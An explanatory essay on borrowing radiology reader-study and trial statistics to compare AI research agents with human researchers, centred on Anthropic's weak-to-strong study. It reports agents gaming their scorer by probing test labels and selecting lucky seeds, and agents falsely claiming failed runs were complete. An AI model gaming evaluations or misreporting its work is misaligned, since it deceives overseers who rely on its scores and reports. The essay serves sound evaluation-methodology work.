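# How to compare AI research agents with human researchers

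## How reader studies work, and what carries over to research

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans, runs and writes up research over many steps with little or no human help. It usually has a computer, where it writes code, trains models, looks at the results and picks the next thing to try. Several groups have now compared such agents with human researchers. The comparison is hard because researchers differ in skill, research problems differ in difficulty, and the people who judge the results may favour one side. Radiology has faced the same trouble for decades. Radiologists who try out a new way of reading mammograms vary in skill, and some patients are much harder to diagnose than others. Radiologists deal with this by running an experiment called a reader study.

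A result from April 2026 shows what AI research might gain by borrowing it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced that nine agents, built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.6, had far outdone two of its researchers on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem is weak-to-strong supervision: train a strong model using only the labels that a weaker model supplies. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

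PGR = (strong model's score after weak training − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after training on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, while the agents reached 0.97 after five days at a cost of about $18,000.

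Even if all of these numbers are correct, it is unclear what they establish. The study used two of its own authors to represent human researchers and a single problem to represent alignment research. The two humans spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new methods and had the humans' code to start from. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Radiologists have had to work out how much each of these design choices matters.

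### A simple reader study

In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) define a reader study as one in which clinicians interpret medical images for a specified task and give an objective answer, such as a rating of the likelihood of disease, so asking radiologists whether they like a tool does not count.

*Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* describes a typical reader study. Seven breast radiologists and one gynaecologist, from different institutes and countries, each read every case twice, once conventionally and once with detection software. In each session, they read half the cases with the software and half without, in a different random order for each reader. Sessions were at least eight weeks apart so that the readers' memories of the images would fade.

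A study scores the readings against a reference standard, which is treated as the truth. For breast cancer this is typically a biopsy, or later follow-up showing that no cancer appeared. The result is the difference in score between the two conditions. Because the same people read the same cases in both conditions, a skilled reader or an easy case helps both equally.

Suppose a reader rates ten women from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. The five with cancer get 90, 75, 60, 55 and 30, and the five without it get 70, 40, 20, 15 and 5. The reader calls back everyone rated above 50.

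- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive: 4 of 5, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative: also 4 of 5, or 80%.

If the same reader instead calls back every woman rated above 25, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 60%, although the reader's ability to tell which women have cancer hasn't changed. To separate skill from caution, radiologists draw the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, and measure the area under it (AUC). The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen woman without. In this example, the woman with cancer has the higher rating in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

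*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes an experiment called VIPER, in which radiologists read sets of mammograms with different proportions of cancers. The ROC curves were nearly identical across the sets, but radiologists called back more women when the set had more cancers.

Like over-eager readers, AI research agents can report too many positives. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) reports on 849 failed runs by ten models in the coding tool Claude Code. In 641 of them, the agent still said in its last message that the work was complete. If that claim counts as a positive test result for success, the test's specificity is about 24%.

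### Several readers, many cases

You can't generalize from one radiologist reading a thousand mammograms to other radiologists, or from twenty radiologists reading one mammogram to other mammograms. How hard a case is also depends on the reader, because readers do better on the kinds of cases they have seen often. According to the National Academies, the reader in a study must represent all radiologists, and the cases must closely resemble the mammograms that a clinic produces.

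A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study uses several readers and many cases, and its analysis allows for variation in both. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers if the conclusions are meant to generalise to other readers as well as other cases. With fewer, it advises limiting the conclusions to the readers in the study. Gallas's rules of thumb are at least three readers for each case and at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases for each reader.

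Published studies are often not much bigger than that. Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 MRMC studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* and found a median of 5.5 readers and 159.5 cases. The smallest numbers were two readers and 28 cases. Half of the studies raised concerns about bias. Some teams plan for differences in skill among readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 500 cases and 17 radiologists, nine of them residents, because the investigators expected residents to vary more than senior radiologists.

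By this standard, Anthropic's comparison supports a conclusion only about the two people and one problem it tested. Wen and colleagues write that their agents "outperform human researchers", which is a claim about human researchers in general. Supporting that claim would require more researchers and more problems, however large the gap between 0.23 and 0.97.

### What the FDA asks for

Computer-aided detection devices are software that marks the parts of an image that may show disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before they go on sale. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, describes how manufacturers should test them. Much of it could serve as a checklist for the Anthropic study.

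The guidance asks for a control arm, normally clinicians reading without the device, who use the same reading method as the device arm and see cases from the same population. Anthropic's two arms had different assignments, since only the agents were asked to come up with new methods. The readers should resemble the device's future users, and the guidance warns about small groups who all come from one clinic. Readers should also get training on the device and the rating scale, using cases that aren't in the test. Petrick and colleagues note that without this training, a study partly measures people learning the tool as they go. The same problem arises when a researcher first sees a codebase on the first morning of a timed study.

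The cases should come from the population in which doctors will use the device, and must be independent of the cases its developers used to build it. The FDA allows manufacturers to add extra diseased or difficult cases, within limits. It also asks for a full account of the reference standard. If clinicians decide the correct answers, the manufacturer should report their number, their qualifications and how it resolved their disagreements, and none of them should also serve as readers. The manufacturer should fix the endpoints and the scoring procedure before the study begins.

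The guidance is strictest about reusing test data. If developers have retrained an algorithm since its last test, the FDA wants it tested on new cases. A manufacturer that wants to reuse old cases should set a small, fixed limit on how many times each case can be used, log every access, recruit new readers, and let the developers see only summary results.

Anthropic's agents worked under nearly the opposite rule. They never saw the correct labels, but they could query the scorer without limit. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Some worked out a test item's label by changing their answer to it and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use for tuning. They also found that capping submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was as tight as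 about ten in hundreds of hours.

Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. It then tested the agents' two best methods on data that the agents had not worked on. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding. When the company applied one of the agents' leading methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it saw no statistically significant improvement. A radiologist would look at these results before the 0.97. The best method still beat the human baseline on both new datasets, but the margins are less certain, and there is no sign yet that the gain holds in a large model.

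Experience with medical devices suggests that such scrutiny is worthwhile. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had put on hold every submission under one product code over several years, each time partly because of how the manufacturer had tested performance or what the tests showed. Many of those manufacturers had already won clearance for similar devices.

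Even a sound reader study is done under laboratory conditions, and its results can differ from those in the clinic. In a screening trial of 42,760 women, digital mammography clearly outperformed film among women with dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68. In the VIPER study, radiologists read images of 716 women from that trial under controlled conditions, and Gallas reports no difference in AUC between digital and film.

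### From diagnosis to research

Each part of a reader study has a counterpart in research.

| Reader study | Comparison of researchers | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Researcher or agent | Two authors; nine agents |
| Case | Research task | One problem, on one dataset of chat preferences |
| Reading, often a matter of minutes | Project of hours or weeks | Seven days for the people, five for the agents |
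| Diagnosis | Finding, method or paper | A training method |
| Reference standard | Whatever the scorer treats as true | Correct labels, hidden from the agents |
| Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Test score or expert judgement | PGR |

One difference, though not the most fundamental, is the AI's role. In most reader studies, readers use the AI as a tool, while in a comparison like Anthropic's it works alone and competes with the human researchers.

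Research seldom has an objective check comparable to a biopsy. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are messier. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) instead took its questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the original authors review the agents' two papers. They rejected both. The agents could do the engineering, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that neither paper made substantive progress. Such verdicts are judgements, and a second expert might reach a different one.

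Research projects also take much longer than readings. Gallas's rule of thumb comes to forty readings per person, which is manageable for a radiologist. Forty one-week projects would take a researcher most of a year, and the median case set in Zhao's review would take about three years. Shorter tasks would make the comparison more practical. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports OpenAI's claim that agents now complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. A researcher could do ten or more of those in a week. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in tests of models from 2024 and 2025, agents did better than human experts when time was short and worse when there was plenty of it. Those models are now old, and the review found no later results for the same tests, so the pattern may have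 changed. It is still a reason not to assume that results from tasks of a few hours apply to month-long projects.

Radiologists in a reader study work independently, but researchers mostly work together. Anthropic's nine agents did too, sharing findings and code as they went. They were therefore more like one team than nine separate readers, and their score of 0.97 is closer to one observation than to nine. Staff also helped by giving each agent a different starting direction. Without this, the agents reached only about three times the human score. It is not obvious whether such a team should be compared with one researcher, two, or a whole group with its usual division of labour.

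A researcher also cannot do the same task twice. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same images, which is plausibly long enough to forget mammograms, since they look much alike after a few hundred. Nobody forgets in four weeks how they solved a research problem. This mostly rules out the most useful feature of the reader study, which is testing the same person on the same case under both conditions. Investigators have to use different tasks or different people for each condition instead. Gallas shows that radiology studies with unpaired readers have more variability and need more readers and cases to reach the same precision.

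An agent, by contrast, can repeat a task with no memory of its last attempt, as many times as someone will pay for. Radiology software has a similar advantage. For breast-imaging devices authorised in the United States, *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* found an average of 1,411 images in tests of the software alone and 274 in reader studies. Repeated runs are valuable because they show how much an agent's results vary, but they also let a laboratory compare the agent's best attempt with a person's only attempt. And if only two people were tested, running the agent a hundred times does not make the estimate of human performance any more certain.

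## What the comparison is meant to show

Whether two people are too few depends on what the study is trying to measure. Statisticians who plan drug trials call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate the *estimand*. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells drug companies to start from a clinical question, define the estimand that would answer it, and only then decide how to collect and analyse the data. A laboratory comparing agents with people can easily do this in reverse, testing two colleagues who happen to be free and deciding afterwards what they represent.

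*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, 2025) lists five components of an estimand: population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after the trial starts and change what a measurement means, as when a patient stops taking the drug. An estimand for research might be the average difference in score, across week-long alignment problems, between one run of a particular agent and one attempt by a researcher who has published on that kind of problem, counting abandoned attempts as zero. Changing any part of this definition may change whether the agent or the researcher scores higher.

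The human side of the comparison is hard to define. A drug used as the comparison in a trial is the same chemical in every hospital, but "a researcher" could be almost anyone. The agent is easier to define, as long as the estimand gives its version and the date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that when a test exposes a weakness in one model, later models may not share it.

Intercurrent events, such as an agent gaming the scorer, can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. In seven runs it does the task as intended and scores 60. In the other three it games the scorer and gets 95. The human researchers average 50.

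- If the investigators count every score as it stands, the agent averages 70.5.
- If they drop the three dishonest runs, it averages 60.
- If they count cheating as failure and enter a zero, it averages 42 and loses.

The FDA calls the first and last of these the "treatment policy" and "composite variable" strategies, and accepts that either can be right, depending on the question. It is more cautious about dropping cases because of what happened during the trial, since the remaining cases may differ from the dropped ones. For example, an agent might cheat mostly on problems it can't solve, and its score on the honest runs would then overstate its ability. Often the most interesting quantity is what the agent would have scored if it couldn't cheat. The surest way to find out is to close the loophole and run the agent again.

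### One agent, several verdicts

"As good as human researchers" covers at least five different claims. The invented scores below show how much these claims can differ. Four researchers each attempt the same four tasks, which are scored out of 100. Four others of similar skill attempt the tasks as a team. The table also gives the scores of the agent and the best published method on each task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
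|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 45 | 75 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Chloe | 50 | 45 | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| Dev | 35 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Team of four | 72 | 66 | 70 | 64 | 68 |
| Best published method | 55 | 80 | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| Agent | 66 | 60 | 52 | 70 | 62 |

The agent beats the average researcher, who scores 50, by 12 points, and Chloe, the strongest individual, by two. It loses to the published methods by two points, to the team by six, and to the best human attempt at each task by 10.5. Those best attempts score 70, 75, 80 and 65, for an average of 72.5. It is therefore true both that the agent outperformed every researcher tested overall and that at least one researcher outperformed it on three of the four tasks.

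The best-attempt figure also depends on how many people the investigators recruit. With only Ana and Ben in the study, the best attempts average 60 and the agent scores higher. Adding Chloe and Dev raises that average by 12.5 points, although neither the agent nor the general standard of researchers has changed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses a best-attempt baseline with at least two experts per task. Any claim based on such a baseline needs to state the number of attempts.

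Comparing the agent with one named expert is fragile in a different way. The agent beats Chloe on three of the four tasks but loses Task 3 by 28 points. Without Task 3, its average lead would have been 12 points instead of two. Chloe may have spent years on that kind of problem or may just have had a good week, and one person's scores aren't enough to tell which.

The human score in Wen and colleagues' study is closest to the row for published methods, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods.

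### Better, equal, or not much worse

After choosing the comparator, investigators have to decide which relationship they want to demonstrate. Let D be the agent's true average score minus the researchers', and let M be the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, fixed in advance. A study gives an estimate of D and a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that are plausible given the data.

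- *Superiority*: the whole interval lies above 0.
- *Non-inferiority*: the whole interval lies above −M. The agent may be worse, but by less than the margin.
- *Equivalence*: the whole interval lies between −M and M. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure as two one-sided tests. One rules out that the agent is worse by M or more, and the other that it is better by M or more.

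With a margin of five points, five possible results come out as follows.

| Interval for D | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 to +8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −3 to +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to +12 | No | Yes | No |
| −4 to −1 | No, it is worse | Yes | Yes |
| −14 to +10 | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, the agent is definitely worse than the researchers but still passes, because the study has shown that the deficit is small. Knowing this may be enough for someone deciding whether to use a much cheaper agent.

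In the last row, the interval includes zero, so the difference is "not statistically significant", but the agent could still be 14 points worse than human experts. People misreport this result as showing that the agent matched them. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never for it. Repeating the study doesn't necessarily help. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, show that if two non-significant results count as a successful replication, investigators can nearly always get one by keeping their samples small. By that standard, a laboratory could make it easier to claim parity with human researchers by testing fewer of them.

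Equivalence and non-inferiority tests remove that incentive, since a small study gives a wide interval, which fails the test. But they create an incentive to choose a generous margin. One validation study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, found that software for reading prostate scans was non-inferior to radiologists, with an AUC of 0.91 against their 0.95. The software passed because the investigators had accepted a 10% difference in performance. It fell short of a perfect score of 1 by nearly twice as much as the radiologists did. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection* reports a stricter test of a different system. The margin was 0.05, and the investigators planned in advance to test for superiority only if the system first proved non-inferior. The system passed both tests, with an AUC of 0.91 against an average of 0.86 for 62 radiologists.

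The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out a two-step method for choosing a margin. The first step is to estimate from earlier trials how much better the standard drug is than a placebo, and take the cautious end of that estimate. The margin may not exceed this figure, since a new drug that lost the whole benefit would be no better than a placebo. The second step is to decide how much of the benefit patients could acceptably lose. When the agency assessed reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, earlier trials had shown that the standard treatment, streptokinase, cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Clinicians judged that a new drug should keep at least half of that lower bound, so the margin was 1.05 points, which reteplase met.

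Researchers can use this approach almost unchanged by replacing the placebo with the code or method that everyone starts from. Suppose the starting code scores 30 and researchers typically raise it to 50, a gain of 20 points with a lower bound of 16. Requiring the agent to keep at least half of that lower bound gives a margin of 8. A margin of 25 would allow an agent that made the code slightly worse to count as non-inferior to a human researcher, even though it might look reasonable on a 100-point scale. The people in Anthropic's study reached a PGR of 0.23, so any margin above that would be too large for the same reason.

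Noise and mistakes tend to hide real differences, so a careless study makes superiority harder to show and non-inferiority easier. For non-inferiority trials, the FDA warns about poor measurement, patients who don't take the drug, and other treatments that overlap with the one under test. Each has a close counterpart in comparisons of agents with human researchers. If the tasks are too hard for anyone to make progress in the time allowed, agents and researchers will look the same. They will also look more alike if the researchers use a chatbot without saying so.

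A trial has assay sensitivity if it could have detected a difference between treatments. Drug companies can rarely check this directly, because giving a placebo to heart attack patients, for example, would be unethical, so they have to argue for it from past trials. Investigators comparing AI agents with human researchers can check it directly. They can score the untouched starting code, or a much older model, and see whether it falls clearly below the human experts. If it doesn't, the study can't show that a newer agent is as good as the experts.

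Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that an AI agent is equal to human researchers. The FDA designed its method to show that a new drug works at all, and says that a successful trial will only rarely support calling two drugs equivalent. Finding an agent non-inferior with a margin of 8 points is a respectable result, but claiming that the agent is as good as human researchers requires a stricter test.

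### Who counts as a human researcher

A margin between an AI agent and humans is useful only if the humans are the right ones to compare it with. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticize AI developers for sometimes reporting that a model beats the human average without making clear how expert the humans were, a point they credit to Wei and colleagues (2025). Under the STREAM reporting standard, written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, a developer who uses a human baseline should describe the sample and how it was recruited, give statistics on human performance, list differences between the human and AI tests, and explain how the human performance was elicited. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues state that this is a standard for reporting and that a badly designed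 baseline could satisfy it.

Qualifications are the easiest thing to report about human participants, but perhaps the least informative. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning who has never worked on weak-to-strong supervision will spend much of the first week learning what others have already tried. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of natural science experiments, selected its human participants more carefully than most studies do. About three quarters had doctorates, and the investigators matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the questions. They recruited these participants separately from the experts who had helped build the test.

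Authors who serve as the human participants in their own study can skew the comparison. They know the task better than an outsider would, which should raise their scores. But they also know which result would make the more exciting paper, and they have other work to do, both of which could affect how hard they try. The net effect is unknown, so it is simpler to recruit people with no stake in the result.

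Outsiders may also put in too little effort. A research task has no natural end, so someone on a flat fee has good reason to stop at the first respectable result. A researcher whose career depends on solving their own problem may keep thinking about it after work. Tying part of the pay to the score narrows this gap, though it probably doesn't close it. Laboratories accept that a model needs good prompts and tools to show what it can do. McCaslin and colleagues use the word "elicited" for people as well, which is a useful reminder that people also need the right conditions to show what they can do.

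How much preparation to allow human subjects depends on what the study is meant to estimate. If a laboratory wants to know whether an agent could replace the staff already working on a problem, its human subjects should do their reading before the timed period begins. If it wants to know who would make faster progress on something new, the reading should fall within the time limit, and the study should count the agent's head start as a real advantage. *SciPredict* included both conditions by having participants and models answer each question once unaided and again after receiving background knowledge.

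Evaluators also have to choose whether to compare the agent with individuals or teams. Hospitals rarely leave a difficult diagnosis to one person. The radiologists who scored 0.95 in the prostate study above had the support of a multidisciplinary team, so the software was being compared with more than individual radiologists. Similarly, it is convenient to test a researcher working alone to a deadline, but scientists don't usually work that way.

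### One eminent political scientist

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI with a single outstanding scholar rather than a representative sample of researchers. Its benchmark, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals for research on American politics with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had been Hall's advisor. Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each read summaries of 22 Snyder papers and then wrote 15 proposals. Doctoral students and AI models graded pairs of one AI proposal and one condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach us more about something important.

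GPT-4 beat Snyder on design 9% of the time, while almost all of the frontier models released since January 2026 beat him on design more often than not. The newest models mostly still lost to him on the importance of the question.

Hall and Myers compared the models' proposals with papers Snyder had already published, many of them written decades ago with the data and by the standards of the time. Snyder himself did not take part, so the evidence doesn't quite show that AI now designs studies better than a top political scientist. A published paper also describes a study that somebody managed to carry out, whereas a proposal can rely on a natural experiment (a situation in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates something like a controlled trial) that would prove unusable once somebody looked at the data. Both differences favour the models on design. On the choice of question, the bias probably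 favours Snyder, because Hall and Myers used his highly cited papers, and papers tend to collect citations because their questions matter to other people. The models' ordinary output was therefore compared with the highlights of his career. The human graders also disagreed about which questions were better, so that half of the result is less certain in any case.

Nor is the comparator strictly one person, since Snyder wrote some of the work with others, including Hall.

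Comparing an agent with a single eminent researcher tells us more if the agent wins than if it loses. An agent that beats an acknowledged master in a fair contest would very likely beat an average member of the profession too, so the study needn't test one. If the agent loses, we learn almost nothing about how it compares with everyone else. The models' questions may be worse than Snyder's and better than those of most political scientists, but we can't tell from SnyderBench, and adding twenty more of Snyder's papers wouldn't help. Hall and Myers say they would like to compare the models' ideas with ones that Snyder hasn't yet published. Both sides would then at least be working in the same year, and no model could have already read the answer.

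### Best expert or average expert

The case for comparing an agent with the average expert is strongest when someone has to choose who or what will do a job. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) make this case for hospitals in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*. Their criterion is whether the AI agrees with the patient's final diagnosis at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 0.05. They argue that for large-scale use, an average radiologist is a more relevant comparison than the joint opinion of two specific radiologists from a trial. Patients get whichever radiologist is on duty, and a laboratory choosing between hiring another researcher and buying more computing time is in a similar position, because it will probably hire a typical applicant. In the invented scores above, the agent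 beats a randomly chosen researcher on a randomly chosen task 13 times out of 16, which is close to the information that laboratory needs.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) use this kind of comparator for a narrower task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They estimate that an experienced researcher agrees with their benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On that evidence, a research manager who wants a second opinion on which project to fund would still do better to ask a colleague rather than the model.

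The weakness of an average is that it depends on who is included. Adding three beginners who score 20 to the four invented researchers would lower the human average from 50 to 37. The investigators therefore have to set the entry requirements before they see any results.

The best-expert baseline is better suited to forecasting when AI will speed up science, because progress in a field depends heavily on its best results. A better training method has to be found only once before everyone can use it, whereas a superb radiologist's skill helps only that radiologist's patients. Agents that beat only the average researcher would add useful labor, but perhaps not discoveries that people would otherwise have missed. The best-expert baseline also makes a claim of superiority harder to dismiss, since nobody can object that the humans were mediocre. However, the top human score reflects luck as well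 as skill, and if the agent can also submit its best of many runs, the result depends on how many tries each side had.

For alignment research, there is an argument for comparing the worst results instead. A flawed safety method spreads as easily as a good one, and a laboratory that hands its safety work to agents relies on their worst work as well as their best. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to scoring models on building AI agents for businesses. Each model builds its system three times, and the lowest of the three results counts for every test item, so one build that doesn't work at all brings the score for that task to zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.1%. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether an applied scientist scored the same way would do better or worse.

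## Variation between researchers, tasks and runs

A laboratory that repeated its comparison with other researchers, other tasks and new runs of the same agent would get a different result. It can use a single study to estimate how much the result would vary, if the study includes enough researchers, tasks and runs. Radiologists have standard methods for this, which they need because they disagree with each other a great deal.

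In *Variability of Radiologists' Mammographic Interpretations and Recommendations for Management* (Howard, Wells and colleagues), ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. One called 16% of the women normal and another 61%. *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists* (Beam, Layde and Sullivan, 1996) found that sensitivity differed by at least 40 percentage points across radiologists, and that the share of healthy women they would send for a biopsy differed by at least 45 points. The area under the ROC curve differed by only about 11%, which suggests that much of the disagreement was over how suspicious a mammogram has to look before a woman needs a biopsy.

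### Two ways to analyse a reader study

An AUC belongs to a whole set of cases. A single patient doesn't have one, so investigators can't just list the patients' AUCs and see how much they vary. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz got around this in 1992 by leaving out one patient at a time and computing a "pseudovalue" for each:

pseudovalue of patient k = N × (AUC with all N patients) − (N − 1) × (AUC without patient k)

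In the invented example of ten women, the reader's AUC was 0.84. Removing the woman with cancer whom the reader rated only 30 raises the AUC to 0.90, so her pseudovalue is 10 × 0.84 − 9 × 0.90 = 0.30. Removing the woman with cancer rated 90 lowers it to 0.80, so her pseudovalue is 1.20. The ten pseudovalues average 0.84. Each is roughly an AUC for one woman, and is low for the women whom the reader got wrong.

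The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method then applies an ordinary analysis of variance to the pseudovalues:

Y_ijk = μ + τ_i + R_j + C_k + (τR)_ij + (τC)_ik + (RC)_jk + e_ijk

Here Y_ijk is the pseudovalue of patient k when reader j reads her images in condition i, for example with or without detection software. μ is the overall average, and τ_i is the effect of the condition, which the investigators want to estimate. R_j is the reader's skill, and C_k is how easy the patient is to diagnose. The terms in brackets are for combinations. For example, (τR)_ij is the extra help that reader j in particular gets from condition i. The last term, e_ijk, is the remaining noise.

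Obuchowski and Rockette's method, from 1995, works with the AUCs themselves:

θ_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

Patients no longer have a term of their own, but they still affect the errors, ε_ij. If the set happens to contain many subtle cancers, every reader's AUC drops at once. The investigators therefore estimate how far the errors move together. Cov1 is the covariance for one reader in two conditions, Cov2 for two readers in the same condition, and Cov3 for two readers in different conditions. With J readers, the test statistic is

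F = MS(T) ÷ [MS(TR) + J × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

where a negative estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 counts as zero. MS(T) is large when the conditions differ, and MS(TR) is large when readers disagree about how much they differ. The covariance term covers luck in the choice of patients. If the patients happen to suit one condition, all the readers in that condition benefit together, and recruiting more readers doesn't average it away.

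In a fully crossed study, where every reader reads every case, the two methods give the same answer if both use the same AUC estimate and the Obuchowski-Rockette analysis estimates its covariances by leaving out one case at a time. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* treats Obuchowski-Rockette as more general because statisticians have extended it to other designs. Dental researchers combined the two methods in *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), leaving out each of 56 cases in turn.

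Both methods normally treat readers and cases as random, meaning samples from larger populations. Investigators can also treat either as fixed, which makes the study look more precise but limits its conclusions to the readers or cases they had. In one experiment, five radiologists used two kinds of MRI to look for tears in the aorta. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses that experiment to calculate how many patients a similar study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With five readers, the study would need 213 patients for the result to apply to other readers and other patients, 166 for it to apply only to other readers, and 126 for it to apply only to other patients. With three readers, and with readers and patients both treated as random, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

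### Comparing software with a panel of readers

These methods were designed for people who read the same cases in two conditions. Software working alone is more like one extra reader, but an unusual one, because the investigators want to know about that particular program rather than a population of programs.

Chakraborty, in *Standalone CAD*, handles this by subtracting. If θ_j is the AUC of radiologist j and θ_0 is the AUC of the software on the same cases, then each radiologist has a lead over the software of

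ψ_j = θ_j − θ_0 = Δ + R_j + ε_j

where Δ is the true average lead, R_j is the radiologist's skill relative to other radiologists, and ε_j is error from the choice of cases. The investigators then test whether Δ is zero, using the Obuchowski-Rockette method for a single condition.

The software would have scored differently on other cases, and a test that compares the radiologists' average with its score as a fixed target ignores this variation. Chakraborty compared nine radiologists with a detection program, both with the cases treated as fixed and with them treated as a random sample. The radiologists averaged 0.849 and the program scored 0.817. With the cases fixed, the radiologists' lead of 0.032 had a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.055 and a p-value of 0.012. With the cases random, the interval was −0.031 to 0.094 and the p-value was 0.32. The data therefore show that radiologists in general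 beat the program on those mammograms, but not whether they would beat it on others.

More radiologists don't solve this problem. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, the software's AUC was 0.007 higher than the average of 18 radiologists, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.062. The software beat ten of the 18. Most of the remaining uncertainty probably came from the cases, since the standard error of the software's own AUC was 0.034. (A standard error is the typical distance between a study's estimate and the truth, due to chance alone.)

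Chakraborty also describes a shortcut that Kooi and colleagues used in 2016 to compare a program with four radiologists. They entered the program's ratings four times, as if it were four identical readers. This gives the right p-value, but the analysis then estimates that the radiologists don't differ from each other at all, which is clearly wrong. Entering nine copies of an agent as nine researchers would probably cause a similar problem.

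Detection software gives nearly the same output each time it processes the same image, so Chakraborty can ignore differences between runs. An AI research agent may try a different idea on every run, so a comparison with human researchers needs an extra term for those differences.

### How precise is a comparison of researchers?

Suppose J researchers each attempt all K tasks once, and the agent attempts each task n times. Write the score of researcher j on task k as

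Y_jk = μ + R_j + T_k + E_jk

where μ is what an average researcher scores on an average task, R_j is how much better or worse this researcher is in general, and T_k is how easy the task is. E_jk is everything peculiar to this researcher on this task, such as useful past experience, a lucky first idea or noise in the scoring. The agent's score on run i is

A_ik = μ + δ + T_k + D_k + r_ik

where δ is the true average gap between the agent and researchers, D_k is how far the gap on task k departs from that average, and r_ik is the luck of one run.

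Now average the agent's scores and subtract the average of the researchers' scores. The easiness of the tasks, T_k, cancels because both sides did the same ones. What remains is

estimated gap = δ + average of D − average of R − average of E + average of r

The average of m independent quantities, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/m. The study has J values of R, K values of D, J × K values of E and K × n values of r, so

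variance of the estimated gap = σ²_R/J + σ²_D/K + σ²_E/(JK) + σ²_run/(Kn)

and its square root is the standard error. Gallas gives a similar formula for reader studies with seven terms, because diseased and healthy cases vary separately.

The formula assumes that the researchers and tasks are random samples of the ones the laboratory cares about. If the laboratory picks two colleagues and a favourite problem, the samples aren't random, and no formula can correct for this.

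This example assumes that scores run from 0 for the starting code to 1 for an excellent solution. The assumed standard deviations are 0.2 for researcher skill, 0.3 for how the gap between agent and human varies from task to task, 0.3 for researcher-by-task variation and noise, and 0.2 for variation between runs. These numbers are only illustrative, and a laboratory should replace them with estimates from a pilot study. With three researchers, eight tasks and six runs per task, the variance breaks down as follows.

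| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
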